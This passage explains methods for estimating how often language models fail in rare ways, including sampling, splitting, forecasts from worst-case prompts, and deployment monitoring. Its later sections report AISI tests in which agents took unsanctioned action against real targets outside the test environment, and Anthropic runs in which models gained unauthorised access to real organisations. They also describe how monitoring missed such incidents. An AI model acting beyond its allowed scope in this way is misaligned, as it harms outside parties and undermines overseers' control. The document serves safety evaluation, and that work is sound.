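A deployed model receives many different prompts, so its failure rate also depends on how often each prompt occurs. In 2024, Wu and Hilton studied a simple version of this problem by feeding random strings to transformers with one, two or four layers and estimating how often each model would choose a particular next token. The true probabilities, which they measured with 4.3 billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

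Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token, gave the best estimates. The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and extends it to cases too rare to observe, so it requires no examples of the rare output. Both approaches beat plain sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a weakness in that ranking. The importance-sampling methods often found no examples of the rarest tokens and so estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which also removed the zeros. A developer estimating the rate of an unknown failure could not make this adjustment.

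Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel splitting to the activations, using the target token's margin over the most likely other token as the score. This was usually more accurate than the earlier extrapolation method when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. The earlier method tended to overestimate, so it did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be for a catastrophic failure. The new method's estimates also depend on a fitted model of the activations, which can be wrong in the rare cases that matter.

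These experiments concern single tokens from very small models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) tests 12 larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their internals. It uses a form of splitting to estimate how often prompts lead to extremely long or repetitive answers. Length is an ideal score for splitting because every extra token brings an answer closer to the threshold.

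Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts by converting random numbers into strings of tokens. This gives every prompt a definite probability, so developers can compare models on the same basis, but the prompts don't resemble what users send. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that their figures don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a small test

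Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They start with each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that an answer sampled from the model shows the unwanted behaviour. When that behaviour is one exact answer, they can calculate the chance from the model's token probabilities instead of sampling until the answer appears.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it approximately follows

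−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-10^8 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10^4 chance. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast is one in 100 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and one in ten for the worst of 100,000.

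In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a standard curve fitted to the whole test set.

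Most forecasts were more accurate than this average suggests, since 72% were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the remaining 28% were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Underestimating the risk could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the standard curve.

The forecasts can also guide a search. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model that could write many attack prompts and an expensive one that could write fewer. They picked the better option 63% of the time, or 79% when the two differed by more than a factor of 100, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice.

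The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test prompts from past queries or a small beta test, but note that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion queries would mean extrapolating over six.

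### Failures common enough to count

Some failures happen often enough that their rate can be measured by repeating a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times across seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real targets outside the test, according to Business Standard's summary of AISI's August report, *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*.

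This is a rate of 8.2%, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. They were not fully independent, because some agents used material that agents in other runs had left behind. The rate is also an average over models that behaved very differently. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 recorded actions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none. If each model had an equal share of the runs, about 17, a model with no recorded actions could still have a rate as high as about 16%.

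The rate also reflects the test conditions. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards against cyber misuse. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, the agents had no specific instruction to avoid the open internet, and the near-impossible tasks may have led them to try unusual approaches. AISI cautioned that it had seen only a few events under conditions unlike real use.

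*AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations. This is about one in 47,000, almost 4,000 times lower than AISI's rate, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's runs were safer in comparable conditions. The incidents happened because a configuration error connected environments that were meant to be sealed to the internet. A rate for this kind of failure should count only the runs in which it was possible. If only 100 runs had the error, for example, the rate among them would be 3%.

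### What search and monitoring each miss

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for. A search needs a definition of success before it starts, and an attacker trained to cause one kind of failure gets no reward for finding another. AISI was measuring cyber skills when it discovered that agents would target real people, which it said it had never seen before. The incidents also involved interactions between agents in separate runs, which a search against one isolated target would miss.

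But incident reports include only what someone notices. AISI had not designed its monitoring to watch runs as they happened, and it discovered the problem when its security team spotted unusual data transfers on the last day of testing. A similar failure without unusual transfers might have gone unrecorded.

Monitoring a deployed model avoids the problem of unrepresentative prompts because the prompts come from real users, but rare failures are hard to pick out from normal traffic. Suppose a detector catches 99% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal queries. With one failure per million and 100 million queries a day, it raises about 99 correct alerts and 100,000 false ones a day. As in the Go-Explore study of a tool-using model, someone has to verify alerts before counting them as failures. The count also omits any failure the detector can't detect, and it begins only after users have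 been exposed.

A search can find a weakness before release and provide a way to test a fix. Its results are also more relevant than ordinary traffic for judging the risk of deliberate attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. Someone whose attacks succeed 1.9% of the time needs about 53 attempts on average, however rarely ordinary users trigger the same failure. If the attacker publishes a working prompt, other people can copy it, and a rare failure can become common.

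Developers can use a search to discover a type of failure, then look for it in a random sample of real queries to estimate how often it occurs. The detector's errors affect this estimate, and if the sample contains no failures of that type, the rule of three gives only an upper bound on the rate. The estimate doesn't cover types of failure that the search missed.

Any such estimate becomes outdated when the system changes. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, so the rate of 10 in 122 no longer describes its tests. If AISI ran another 122 tests and saw no unsanctioned actions, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%.
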